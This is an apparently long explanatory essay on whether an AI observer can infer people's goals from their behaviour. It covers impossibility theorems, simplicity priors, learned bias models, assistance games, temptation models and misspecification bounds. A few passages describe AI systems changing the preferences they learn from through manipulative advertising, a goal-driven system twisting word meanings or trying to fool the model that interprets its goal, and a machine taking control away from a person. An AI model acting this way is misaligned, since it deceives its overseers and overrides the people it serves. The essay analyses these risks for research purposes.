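A judge who picks A 73 per cent of the time has log-odds of about 1 for A. She may think A is better by 2, give the choice half her attention and have no default, which gives 0.5 × 2 + 0 = 1. Or she may think B is better by 3, give the choice her full attention and have a default of 4 towards A, which gives −3 + 4 = 1. The paper proves that for any set of rewards and attention levels, some set of defaults reproduces the judge's choices exactly. A larger model or more comparisons would not help by itself, because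 both explanations fit every new comparison equally well.

If we assume the judge has no defaults, she must prefer answer A to answer B, since attention cannot be negative. But we still don't know how strongly she prefers it, because the gap between the two answers could be 1 with full attention or 10 with a tenth of it.

### How badly an observer could do

An observer that cannot tell what a person wants might hope to find some cautious policy that works tolerably well whatever the answer is. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out with a bound on regret, which here means how far a policy falls short of the best one:

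max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)

Here π is the observer's own policy. The left side is the policy's regret under the reward function that makes that regret largest, and the maximum on the right is the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function. So whatever policy the observer chooses, the person might have a goal for which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

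The proof compares a reward function with its negative, using the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst policies. Suppose the best policy earns 10 and the worst earns −6, a gap of 16. If the observer's policy earns 4, its regret is 6. Under the negative reward function, the policy that earned −6 now earns 6 and is the best available, while the observer's policy earns −4, so its regret is 10. The two regrets add up to 16 whatever the observer does, so at least one must be 8 or more.

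The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong. A robot that suspects its reward for showering is corrupt might bake cakes instead, but for all it knows, the shower reward is genuine and the cake reward is corrupt. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates the same limit with two states. If an observer knows only that one of them is worth being in, it can do no better in the worst case than alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value whichever one it is.

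This is a worst-case result, and it does not imply that an observer of real people is likely to do so badly. The reward functions in the proof include absurd ones, which an observer could mostly ignore if it gave them almost no probability. But it would need a reason for calling them absurd. When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper arguing that this preference does not solve the problem.

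### Why short descriptions do not help

*Kolmogorov complexity* measures an object's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. An observer that follows this version of Occam's razor gives each pair of planner and reward function a prior probability that halves with every extra bit in its description. The hope is that "wants orange, looks a few steps ahead" has a short description and that the degenerate pairs have long ones.

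The degenerate pairs may instead be among the simplest of all pairs compatible with the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they are, provided that the programming language can express the few operations involved briefly. A program can contain the shortest description of a compatible pair and run that pair's planner on its reward function to obtain the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into the indifferent planner and add a reward of zero. Similar instructions produce the other two degenerate pairs. If the shortest compatible pair takes a million bits and these instructions take 50, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,050.

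A description of a person can pair their goals with a way of choosing actions based on those goals. It can be proved that reversing both parts hardly changes the description's length, since it takes only two minus signs. A person's real goals and their exact opposite therefore have descriptions of nearly equal length.

But pairs that are nearly equal in simplicity can still differ greatly in probability. If the prior halves with each extra bit of length, a difference of 50 bits changes the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁵. If the reasonable pair happened to be the shortest by that much, an observer using Occam's razor might be almost certain of it. (The reversed pair could be a closer rival, because a program that searches for the smallest number need be no longer than one that searches for the largest.) So the proofs limit how much simplicity can count against the degenerate pairs. To show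 that simplicity favours them, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the reasonable pair to be considerably longer.

They present this as an informal conjecture, without proof. They call a pair "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgements about what is rational. They say the arguments for the conjecture are mostly qualitative because a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably already solve the problem.

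One argument is that such a pair contains a great deal of detail about human biases. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. The pair has to specify how large this *anchoring* bias is for each person and each product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs don't need this detail, because the indifferent and greedy ones imply that the person never makes a mistake, and the anti-greedy one implies that she makes the same mistake every time.

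A second argument is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The Allais paradox is a pair of gambles where many people's choices break the rules of expected utility. In work on it, people differed over which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after the experimenters argued with them. If two thoughtful people can watch the same behaviour and divide it differently into goals and errors, choosing between their answers requires information about the judge as well as the person judged. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for making this division without finding one, though they accept that this is no proof.

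A serious objection to the conjecture is that although the reasonable pair may be very complicated, so is human behaviour, and only their relative complexity matters for the razor. If people really do have goals and pursue them with a limited planner, the shortest way to generate their behaviour might be to write down those goals and that planner. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would need the same description to produce the policy, plus a few instructions for disguising it. Similarly, one can always replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that ever happens, but nobody takes this as a reason to give up on simple laws.

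A reasonable pair both generates the behaviour and identifies which parts of it are mistakes. Identifying the mistakes takes extra bits unless some short rule can recover them from the behaviour, and nobody has found such a rule. The comparison with physics is also weaker than it looks, because a physicist who only wants to predict what will happen can use any description that gives the right predictions, whereas an observer trying to help needs the right split.

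This answer is plausible, but it relies on the failure to find a rule, which is weak evidence about what an observer with unlimited computing power might find. The argument from disagreement seems stronger to me than the argument from detail, if only because no single shortest program could match several conflicting judgements.

The result also depends on the programming language. A language could be designed so that the reasonable pair is a single symbol and every other pair is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

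### Charging for computation time

People think with limited time, so an observer might do better to penalise slow planners as well as long descriptions. This looks promising at first because the greedy pair wastes computation. To find the action with the highest reward, it has to check every available action against what the person would do, so with 20 actions it runs the whole policy 20 times.

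Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures in an appendix. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the description, and the other adds the running time itself. If the greedy pair needs 20 runs instead of one, the first measure adds only about 4 extra bits. The second can add far more, such as 19 million if one run takes a million steps.

Neither measure removes the problem. The indifferent planner never uses its reward function, so it runs about as fast as the person's own policy. The greedy pair can avoid its extra runs if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. The planner then detects that the program only checks for what the person would do, runs the policy once and takes that action. The same shortcut works for the anti-greedy pair. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch this proof, and the shortcut depends on the extra assumption that the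 planner can read the program.

They also consider limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner. A reward of zero satisfies the first limit, and the greedy planner satisfies the second. Requiring the reward function and planner to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy planner in the rest. They conclude from the cases they tried that no form of simplicity seems sufficient, but they do not prove it.

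### Assuming that people are limited optimisers

A commenter on Christiano's post proposed a different prior. The observer would treat the person as an optimiser with limited computing power and an unknown goal, and would favour simple goals and planners that are fast and roughly correct. Such an observer learns most about goals from easy decisions, where a limited optimiser rarely makes mistakes.

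For example, a woman chooses to keep £1,000 rather than burn it. Later she loses £1,000 by guessing wrongly whether the billionth digit of pi is odd. If she wants money and has limited computing power, she would certainly keep the cash and would guess wrong half the time, so her behaviour has a probability of 0.5. If she wants money and can compute anything, she would never guess wrong, so the probability is 0. If she wants to be rid of her money, she would have burned it, so the probability is also 0. The observer correctly concludes that she wants money and could not work out the digit. This is how Griffiths would like a superintelligent system to interpret the failure to cure cancer.

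Another possibility is a woman who wants to be rid of her money, has the same limited computing power and always picks the option that looks worst for that goal. She would keep the cash and miss the digit half the time, so the probability of the observed behaviour is also 0.5 for her. Only the prior excludes her, through what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, that planners may fall short of their goal but do not aim at the opposite.

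The greedy pair is harder to exclude because its planner is fast and never makes a mistake. The observer has to reject it on the grounds that its goal is as complicated as a complete record of the person's behaviour. The earlier proof shows that a prior on the total length of planner and goal would not be enough, so the observer must penalise complexity in the goal more than in the planner. That could easily lead it to a goal that is too simple. Christiano suspects that the most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising is something like "reproductive success", a simple goal that people pursue fairly competently but not what most of them want a machine to pursue for them.

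Defenders of the prior can still admit that it is an assumption without weakening their case much, because an assumption can be justified without being proved from behaviour. Hardly anyone believes that people systematically seek what they like least, and in the maze, removing the reversed planners alone brings the probability of orange back to 0.83. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* similarly suggests that resource rationality may avoid the problem where simplicity does not.

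The larger difficulty is that the assumption still allows many of the readings people argue about, even though it excludes those nobody believes. The woman with the unused gym membership is a reasonably good optimiser whether she wants to be fit or prefers the sofa. Armstrong makes this point in reply to a reader who suggested a similar proposal below his post on the theorem. He says that rejecting any particular reward function takes at most one bit of information, but so many others remain that identifying the right one takes a huge amount.

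Another participant in that discussion asked how anyone would know that such assumptions were always correct, or that there were enough of them. The assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want could mislead an observer. If human actions were making some disaster more likely without anyone understanding how, an observer relying on this assumption might infer that people wanted the disaster.

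*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that methods which use only behaviour must rely on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to actions, and looks for other evidence to replace some of those assumptions. The theorem limits what an observer can learn from behaviour alone, so looking for other evidence is a reasonable response.

### Whether there is a definite goal to find

All of this assumes that the person has a goal and that the difficulty is identifying it. Christiano is not sure of that. He can imagine progress in cognitive science one day answering the question of what a person wants, but he thinks it is much more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

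*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives a reason to take this seriously. It argues that people construct preferences when they need them, out of reasons and values such as honesty, beauty or health, rather than keeping a finished list. In the paper's account of a decision, a person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against one another as far as she can, and then acts on the result.

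The second stage can fail to produce an answer. The paper's example is someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better and yet not regard them as equal, since a small improvement to one would not make her prefer it. If she moves, an observer that assigns one number to each country will conclude that she values security more than freedom. But she may have had no such preference until she had to choose, and might have chosen differently if she had heard the options in another order.

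This account makes the ambiguity worse in one respect, because the observer must divide behaviour among three hidden stages instead of two and so has more ways to explain the same choice. The paper acknowledges that decisions alone may reveal too little about the values behind them. It suggests that language models could supply some of what is missing, because they have learned from human writing how people use words like "helpful".

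The best answer is that people still construct their preferences from something. The paper suggests that an observer could in principle work backwards through the three stages and infer the values, which may well be steadier than the choices they lead to. Many preferences also stay the same however one asks about them. Someone dying of cancer who wants to be cured does not change her mind when the doctor rephrases the question. And Christiano's problem requires only a reasonable approximation, not a complete ranking, and the approximation could allow for some questions about what a person wants having no answer. An observer would then do well to leave the choice between the two countries to the person choosing.

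That answer works less well when the observer can influence the preferences it is trying to learn. Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. The agent may always want to press the first button, but be forced to press the second by something like coercive brain surgery when the switch is on. It may always want to press the second button, but be free to do so only when the switch is on. Or the switch may change what it enjoys. The agent's complete program is this rule for pressing buttons, which is consistent with all three accounts.

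A system can influence the behaviour from which it infers a person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows someone manipulative advertisements and naively concludes that she really likes the products when she buys them. She may have come to want them, or the advertisements may have led her to act against what she still wants, and her purchases are compatible with either. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system which helps to form people's preferences also helps to produce the evidence it uses to judge its own success. If its only aim is to satisfy the preferences people express, it can succeed by changing those preferences.

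## What can be added to behaviour to make inference possible

An observer of real people seldom has to rely on behaviour alone. It may know what they wanted on some occasions, share human ideas about what counts as a mistake, or be able to ask them what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour fits every goal until the observer assumes something about how the person turns goals into actions. Each addition to behaviour has to supply such an assumption, and will mislead the observer if the assumption is false.

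### Learning the planner from known goals

An observer that knew what a woman wanted in a thousand situations, and what she did in each, could learn how she turns goals into actions. It could then infer her goals in other situations without anyone having to list her biases first. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network as the planner. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. She was probably too optimistic, but an observer that attributed her behaviour to steep discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night. A machine trying to help her might then delete her draft so that she could write it again.

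The tests used simulated agents on maps of 14 by 14 squares. Seven squares on each map carried a reward or a penalty, and moves sometimes sent the agent sideways. One agent planned perfectly. Two discounted the future hyperbolically, one naively and one with foresight, and another looked only a few steps ahead. An overconfident agent expected its moves to succeed more often than they did, so it walked close to penalties, while an underconfident one took long detours around them. Each of the six agents also had a noisy version that chose moves by the Boltzmann rule.

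The network takes a map and a reward function and gives the probability of each move from each square. Its structure is based on value iteration, a standard method that finds the best policy by repeatedly updating each square's value from its neighbours' values. Researchers can train the network to learn the agent's planner by holding the rewards fixed and adjusting the network until its moves match the agent's. They can also hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards to find ones that would make such a planner behave as the agent did.

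In Shah and colleagues' first method, the observer learned the planner from 7,000 maps whose rewards it knew, then inferred the rewards on 1,000 others. In the second, it knew no rewards but assumed that the agent was nearly rational. It first trained a network to imitate a perfect planner and used it to guess the rewards on 8,000 maps. It then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the agent's behaviour. Both methods assume that the agent plans in the same way on every map.

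An observer's score is the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goals, as a percentage of the most it could earn. The table shows the average of the published scores, separately for agents with and without noise.

| What the observer assumes about the planner | Six agents without noise | Six agents with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
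| Boltzmann rule | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned, with some goals known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned, starting from perfect planning | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Near-perfect planning, calculated exactly without a learned network | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions overall, mostly because each was badly wrong about noise in half the cases. For the six agents without noise, five of which were biased, learning did no better than assuming perfect planning. Shah and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy. An agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals where that square is, and a helper needs to know little else. The clearest evidence that learning a bias can help comes from the noisy versions of the two hyperbolic discounters, for which the method with known goals scored about 99 per cent and the Boltzmann rule about 76 per cent.

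Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed. When the agent planned perfectly, an exact calculation scored 98 per cent, while both learned planners scored below 90. They conclude that learning a bias helped much less than using an approximate network hurt, and that an observer will need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future. But exact calculation also depends on a suitable assumption, as the last row of the table shows. It did best on the agents without noise, even the biased ones, but failed on most of the noisy ones, presumably because its model of the agent included very little noise.

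Without its starting guess, the second method's score fell to 3 per cent, about what one would get by pursuing random rewards. Yet the version without the guess was better at predicting what agents would do on new maps. For the perfect planner, it predicted 72 per cent of moves correctly, compared with 64 per cent with the guess. This is the failure that Christiano worried about, in which an observer predicts people well but does not know what they want. Milli proves more generally that one model of a person can predict her behaviour better than another and still be worse for inferring her goals.

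Both methods could go wrong with real people, who may not plan in the same way in every part of their lives. A surgeon might plan her operations carefully and her retirement badly. One of the methods also requires knowing some of a person's goals exactly, which Shah called unrealistic in practice in a 2020 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. Filan suggested that experimenters could come close to this by paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning. But two tickets are worth twice as much as one only to someone who weighs probabilities as the theory of rational choice requires, and the Allais paradox suggests that many people do not.

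An observer can make do with less if it knows how to interpret one kind of action. Milli and her colleagues applied this idea to millions of Twitter users. They assumed that someone who clicks "See less often" on a post does not value it. From this and assumptions about how the actions depend on one another, their model learned how much each of the other actions reveals about value. In the model, sharing a post was stronger evidence of value than replying to it, and replying was stronger evidence than clicking on it. Ranking sharing above replying seems sensible, since people often reply to posts that annoy them. But the researchers had no independent record of what users valued, and they acknowledge that choosing a different signal would slightly change what "value" means.

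### What people share when they read one another

Most people who see a man patting his pockets outside a locked door will guess that he has lost his keys. Armstrong and Mindermann ask how people can do this when their theorem applies to human observers too. They answer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These are the normative assumptions they want to give to machines.

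The argument is good evidence that people share such assumptions, but weaker evidence that the assumptions are true, since people tend to overrate one another's rationality. People can sometimes check, for example when the man at the door explains that he was looking for his phone, but they still have to assume that he is telling the truth.

In an appendix about a poker game, Armstrong and Mindermann sketch one way to use a normative assumption. Alice holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so the better hand will win the money.

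She may call because she wants the money and judges from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may call because she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win, and judges from his confidence that he has the tens. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead to the same action.

An observer that could read the program in Alice's head might be able to tell whether she wants to win or lose. If the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above a half, she seems to want to win. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below a half, she seems to want to lose.

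This adds evidence that behaviour cannot provide, but it requires assuming that people generally want the outcomes their thinking steers towards, because a planner that always worked against its own goal could run either program. The observer also has to know what each part of the program represents. That is easy when a programmer has labelled one quantity "chance of winning", but harder with a brain, which has no labels. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that, in practice, one would watch Alice in other situations, such as a hand where she knew Bob's cards, but they point out that interpreting such evidence already involves many normative assumptions.

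It is also unclear whose judgements to use. People can be unreliable judges of which of their own actions were mistakes, though letting them decide might seem fairest. Their assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and they tend to overlook their own biases. Two honest interviews with the same woman could therefore produce different accounts of what she wants.

Knowing a person's goals does not settle what a machine may do about her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a machine *overrides* a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves that function badly. Manipulative advertising is a mild example. But the definition has no natural baseline, so failing to make her perfectly rational also counts as overriding. A machine that took the definition literally would serve her best by taking control away from her.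 They note that their framework does not yet include ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination. To respect these, a machine would need further assumptions about how to help people as well as what they want.

### Language models as a store of human judgements

Writing these assumptions down by hand would take a very long time, but people have already put many of them into books, letters and arguments on the internet. Armstrong proposed taking them from this writing in *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*. A language model has learned from a great deal of it, so the model may be able to infer what somebody wanted from a description of what they did.

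Armstrong was partly answering Russell, who had questioned whether the impossibility result mattered in practice. Russell's example was a game that Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. It would be ridiculous to suggest that Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake. Armstrong agreed, but replied that he had tried to lose at chess to his young daughter and sometimes failed, because he could not get her to see the obvious trick available to her. An observer could not distinguish the two cases from the moves alone, and would need to know who was playing, what was at stake, and that $700,000 in prize money matters more to people than $700,000 in Monopoly money.

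Armstrong tested this on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. He told it that Kasparov was playing Deep Blue for $700,000 and had moved his queen to a slightly worse square than he could have, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. The model answered that he definitely did, citing the money and the prestige. Armstrong then changed the opponent to Kasparov's young daughter, whom her father was trying to encourage to play. The model answered that it was hard to be certain, but Kasparov probably cared more about encouraging her than about winning.

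Both answers are sensible, but the test was easy. The second question already included Kasparov's goal of encouraging his daughter, so the model hardly had to infer it. It also included which move was better, so the model did not have to judge the chess. Armstrong reports that GPT-3 did reasonably well on a few other examples, but he chose ones that are obvious to people. The test dates from around the start of 2023, and language models have improved greatly since then, so it is better evidence that the approach is possible than of how well it would work now.

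One reader got the same results from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, but the original version gave a wide range of unhelpful answers. The original may have absorbed the same judgements and been bad at answering questions. But if the extra training shaped the judgements themselves, they depend partly on whom OpenAI asked for feedback and what it told them to look for.

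Another reader suggested using the model in the opposite direction, to estimate how likely an action would be under each goal. People seldom write down accurately why somebody did something, but they often describe what people with a given goal do. The observer could then use the model's estimates in Bayes' rule. Suppose the model estimates that a strong player leaves his queen undefended in 2 per cent of games when he wants to win and in 30 per cent when he wants to lose. If fathers playing their young daughters are equally likely to want either, there is a 94 per cent probability that a father who leaves his queen undefended wants to lose. If only one champion in a thousand wants to lose a prize match, there is still a probability of about 98.5 per cent that a champion who does the same wants to win. The observer gets an assumption about the planner from the model and the starting probability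 of each goal from the context.

If those estimates are wrong, the conclusion will be too. A model trained on human writing may have learned people's habit of overrating one another's rationality, along with their better judgements. Armstrong adds two caveats. The method works on descriptions, so something has to ensure that the words refer to the right things in the world. A machine that writes well about human flourishing is little use if it means something different by "human" or "flourishing". The machine would also have to extend such words to situations nobody has written about yet. Some readers expected capable models to manage this without much trouble. Armstrong replied that a system with a goal expressed in words would have a reason to push the words towards meanings that made the goal easier to achieve. Keeping that system separate from the model that interprets the goal might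 help, but he thought the system could then try to fool the model.

### Asking instead of watching

A machine can also involve the person in the inference. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game, also called an *assistance game*, between a person and a robot. Only the person knows the reward function, but the robot receives the same reward she does. The robot therefore has a reason to find out what she wants, and she has a reason to teach it.

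They argue that behaving efficiently is often a poor way to teach. A woman who makes coffee as quickly as possible shows a watching robot that she likes coffee, but not where she keeps the spare beans or what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long. The robot would learn more if she explained these things and it asked questions, such as what the button with the steam symbol does.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she makes what she likes best, she makes two paperclips. A robot that initially considers every θ equally likely will conclude that she prefers paperclips, probably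 by a wide margin, and make 90 more. The total reward is 92 × 0.52, or about 47.8.

If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.04 on her own two items, but the robot then makes 50 of each and the total value is 51. This is her best choice whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, because it gives the robot information about θ that she would have hidden by maximising the value of her own two items.

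But people may not teach as the robot expects. Milli proves that in games of this kind, it is safer for the robot to assume that the person is simply pursuing her goal than to assume that she is teaching, and experiments with human data support this. In the office supplies example, a robot making the simpler assumption could take one of each as a sign that she valued paperclips and staples equally, and it would still make 50 of each.

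In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell uses these games to support three broader principles for designing machines. A machine's only purpose should be to realise human values, it should begin uncertain about what they are, and it should learn about them from people's choices. A machine built this way has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it estimates a 60 per cent chance that its plan is worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. If she can recognise a bad plan and will switch the machine off before it does any harm, letting her decide is worth 6 on average. A machine that was certain of her values would expect no benefit from letting her decide.

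The example assumes that she judges the plan correctly. Russell claims only that such machines are provably beneficial in simple cases, under assumptions that are reasonable but not strictly true. One of the original assumptions was that the person is rational. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve the games, which also lets researchers relax this assumption. But Milli points out that the machine still needs a model of how the person's actions relate to what she wants.

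The obvious objection to asking people what they want is that their answers come from the same limited mind as their behaviour. Someone who cannot foresee what a new motorway will do to her town cannot reliably say whether she wants it. The non-uniqueness theorem also applies to answers, because a complete policy includes how she would answer any question. And if people construct some of their preferences only when they need them, asking about a preference may help to create it.

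But a machine that can ask questions can choose ones that the person is good at answering. In the earlier maze example, the flexible observer favoured blue after the hard maze, and more hard mazes would not have changed that. It could instead have asked which exit the agent would choose if both were easy to reach. If such answers are right nine times in ten, the observer would have learned as much from the answer "orange" as it did from watching the agent in the easy maze. It would still be assuming that the agent was trying to answer truthfully.

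### Choosing a restaurant before dinner

Milli shows how much the choice of question can matter when a person gives in to temptation. Suppose a dieter hides her biscuits at the back of a cupboard but sometimes eats them anyway. A machine that took every lapse as evidence of what she wanted might move the biscuits to the kitchen table.

Milli uses a model by the economists Gul and Pesendorfer in which a person makes two choices. First, while thinking calmly, she chooses a menu, for instance by picking a restaurant. Later, when she is hungry and can smell the food, she chooses a dish from that menu. Each dish x has a value c(x), which is what it is worth to her on reflection, and a temptation t(x). At the table, she picks the dish with the highest c(x) + t(x). Beforehand, she values a menu A at

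U(A) = max over x in A of [c(x) + t(x)] − max over x in A of t(x)

The second term is a penalty for having something tempting on the menu, even if she resists it. The table compares two people who behave identically during the meal.

| | Wants salad, tempted by cake | Wants cake, tempted by salad |
|---|---|---|
| Salad: value on reflection + temptation | 5 + 0 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Cake: value on reflection + temptation | 2 + 4 = 6 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
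| Choice at the table, if both are available | Cake | Cake |
| Value of a menu with only salad | 5 | 2 |
| Value of a menu with only cake | 2 | 5 |
| Value of a menu with both | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 − 3 = 3 |

Milli proves that examples like this always exist. Any number of choices observed at the table could also have come from a second person who, on reflection, ranks every dish in the opposite order from the first. An observer therefore cannot learn what someone wants on reflection from more data of the same kind.

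Asking people which restaurant they would choose can make inference possible. The first person would rather go to a restaurant that serves only salad than one that serves both dishes, while the second would rather have both available. For any two dishes, two such comparisons show which one a person would order and which one tempts her more. A third comparison, between a menu with only one dish and a menu with only the other, shows which she prefers on reflection.

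The number of comparisons also stays manageable. Twenty dishes can form more than a million menus, but a menu's value depends only on the dish she would order and the most tempting dish on it. That leaves at most 210 groups of menus to rank, which takes fewer than 2,000 comparisons. This is still a lot to ask of one person, but Milli shows that an approximate ranking needs fewer comparisons, and the number needed grows only slightly faster than the number of dishes.

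This partly answers the objection that a limited mind gives limited answers. The same person can be a poor guide to her goals at one moment and a good one at another, and an observer that knows this can ask at the right time. But the theorem covers only people who fit the model exactly, and Milli did not test it on real diners.

Milli's method also requires a person who can foresee her own temptation. A naive planner like Alice expects to order the salad, so she would not mind if the menu also had cake. From her answers, the observer would correctly learn that she prefers salad on reflection, but it would also conclude that she will order it, and so would see no reason to help her avoid the cake.

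Treating what a person chooses when calm as what she truly wants is a normative assumption. It is easy to accept for someone who hides biscuits from herself, but harder to accept for someone who plans a severe diet every January and is happier each February when she gives it up.

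## How far a wrong model of the person misleads the observer

Nobody has a perfect model of how people turn goals into actions, so an observer of real people will always face some *misspecification*, a mismatch between the planner it assumes and the person's actual one. If small errors in the assumed planner cause only small errors in the inferred goal, engineers can start with a simple model and improve it. But if such errors can make the inferred goal completely wrong, a model that looks nearly right may be dangerous, and its builders might not find out until the observer acts on that goal.

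### Predicting well with the wrong goal

In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe how an observer can misread what a person knows, what she can do and what she is working towards. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer that assumes she knew the opening hours will conclude that she wanted a walk. A man who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about his preferences. An observer that reads a woman's keystrokes and has no model of forgetting might infer that she intends to keep resetting her passwords.

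Mistakes about actions can be just as misleading. If the observer wrongly thinks that a man can drive, his hour-long walk to work looks like evidence that he likes walking. Even recognising an action can require a theory of the person's mind. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which somebody attacks an airline pilot, who hits back by reflex. It is debatable whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values. But if software labels it as an ordinary action before the inference begins, the observer will treat it as evidence, and will never see the mental process that could show whether the label was right.

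Long-term plans are harder still, because the observer may see only the tedious part. In one simulation, a woman has nine days to finish a boring task and leaves it until the last day. Finishing early is slightly better, so a perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all. After six days, an observer that assumes rational choice with some random noise is very confident that the task is worth less to her than the effort. When she does it on the ninth day, the observer attributes her behavior to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. An observer that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care. A machine using the simpler model might have cancelled the task for her in the first week.

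Checking the observer's predictions may not reveal that it has inferred the wrong goal. Suppose someone does dull work for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys dull work predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. A model that has her goal right but wrongly predicts that she will take two days off is correct on only 98. An engineer who chose the more accurate model would pick the one with the wrong goal, and would discover the mistake only if a short cut to the real goal appeared and the person took it.

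The better model might still predict finer details more accurately, such as which dull tasks she chose and in what order. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but point to a discouraging precedent. Linguists have good reasons to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet language models built around such trees predicted the next word less well than models that ignored them. Understanding a mechanism improves prediction only if the mechanism affects the outcome often enough to make up for errors in describing it.

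The data make this worse, because companies have short records of very many people but rarely a full record of one person's life over several years. If support for a candidate rises by 2 points between two polls of different people, 2 per cent of voters may have switched to her, or 6 per cent may have switched to her and 4 per cent away. Snapshots of many people at work similarly don't show who is at which stage of which plan. Online services follow some people for years, but they might record a student reading her course notes every night and have no record of her exam.

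In these cases, a long enough record or an unusual situation could eventually show that the inferred goal is wrong. Neither would do so for a smoker who would continue to smoke even if a treatment could reliably cure his addiction, perhaps because he denies the danger or expects to relapse. The hypothesis that he values smoking predicts what he does across a wide range of imagined situations but may still be false. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this ambiguity is general, and better prediction will not remove it. The results below therefore mostly concern an easier problem, in which a true reward function exists and the researchers ask how close the observer gets to it.

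### A tiny quirk and a very wrong goal

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the error in the observer's model by comparing the probabilities it gives to each action with the person's real ones:

D = Σ P(a, person) × log [P(a, person) / P(a, model)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, is 0 when the model is exactly right. If a woman turns left 80 per cent of the time and the model expects 70 per cent, D is about 0.026.

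The paper shows that D can be as small as one likes while the observer gets the goal badly wrong. In its example, an action can take any value from 0 to 1, like the setting of a dial. The person has a favourite setting, θ, and the observer assumes that she follows the Boltzmann rule, so that she tends to choose settings near θ. In fact, if her favourite is very close to 0, she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting within a minute distance of 1. If that distance is less than a trillionth of the dial, she still chooses such a setting less than once in a thousand tries, so the model describes her almost perfectly. But if the observer has seen only one choice, and it was 1, the observer will conclude that her favourite setting is about 1 when it is about 0.

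The general theorem covers any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any finite set of observations. For any such combination, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, but whose goal is so far from the inferred one that the squared error is more than half the maximum. The observed settings are also the ones she is individually most likely to choose.

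Hong and colleagues doubt that this would happen in practice, and the example supports their doubt. Someone has to place the quirk exactly where the observer happened to look. The observations are also not typical of the person, because one setting on a continuous dial can be more probable than any other even though she almost never chooses anything near it. A quirk like this would do little to mislead an observer that had seen a thousand of her choices.

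### When the error stays in proportion

The good news depends on a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again later. If it holds for both the person and the model,

average squared error in the goal ≤ (2 / c) × average D

where c measures how sharply behaviour distinguishes one goal from another. The average on the right covers only situations that the person gets into, so the model can be wrong about the rest at no cost. A more accurate model then gives a better guarantee, although slowly. Because the formula bounds the squared error, cutting D to a hundredth cuts the guaranteed error only to a tenth.

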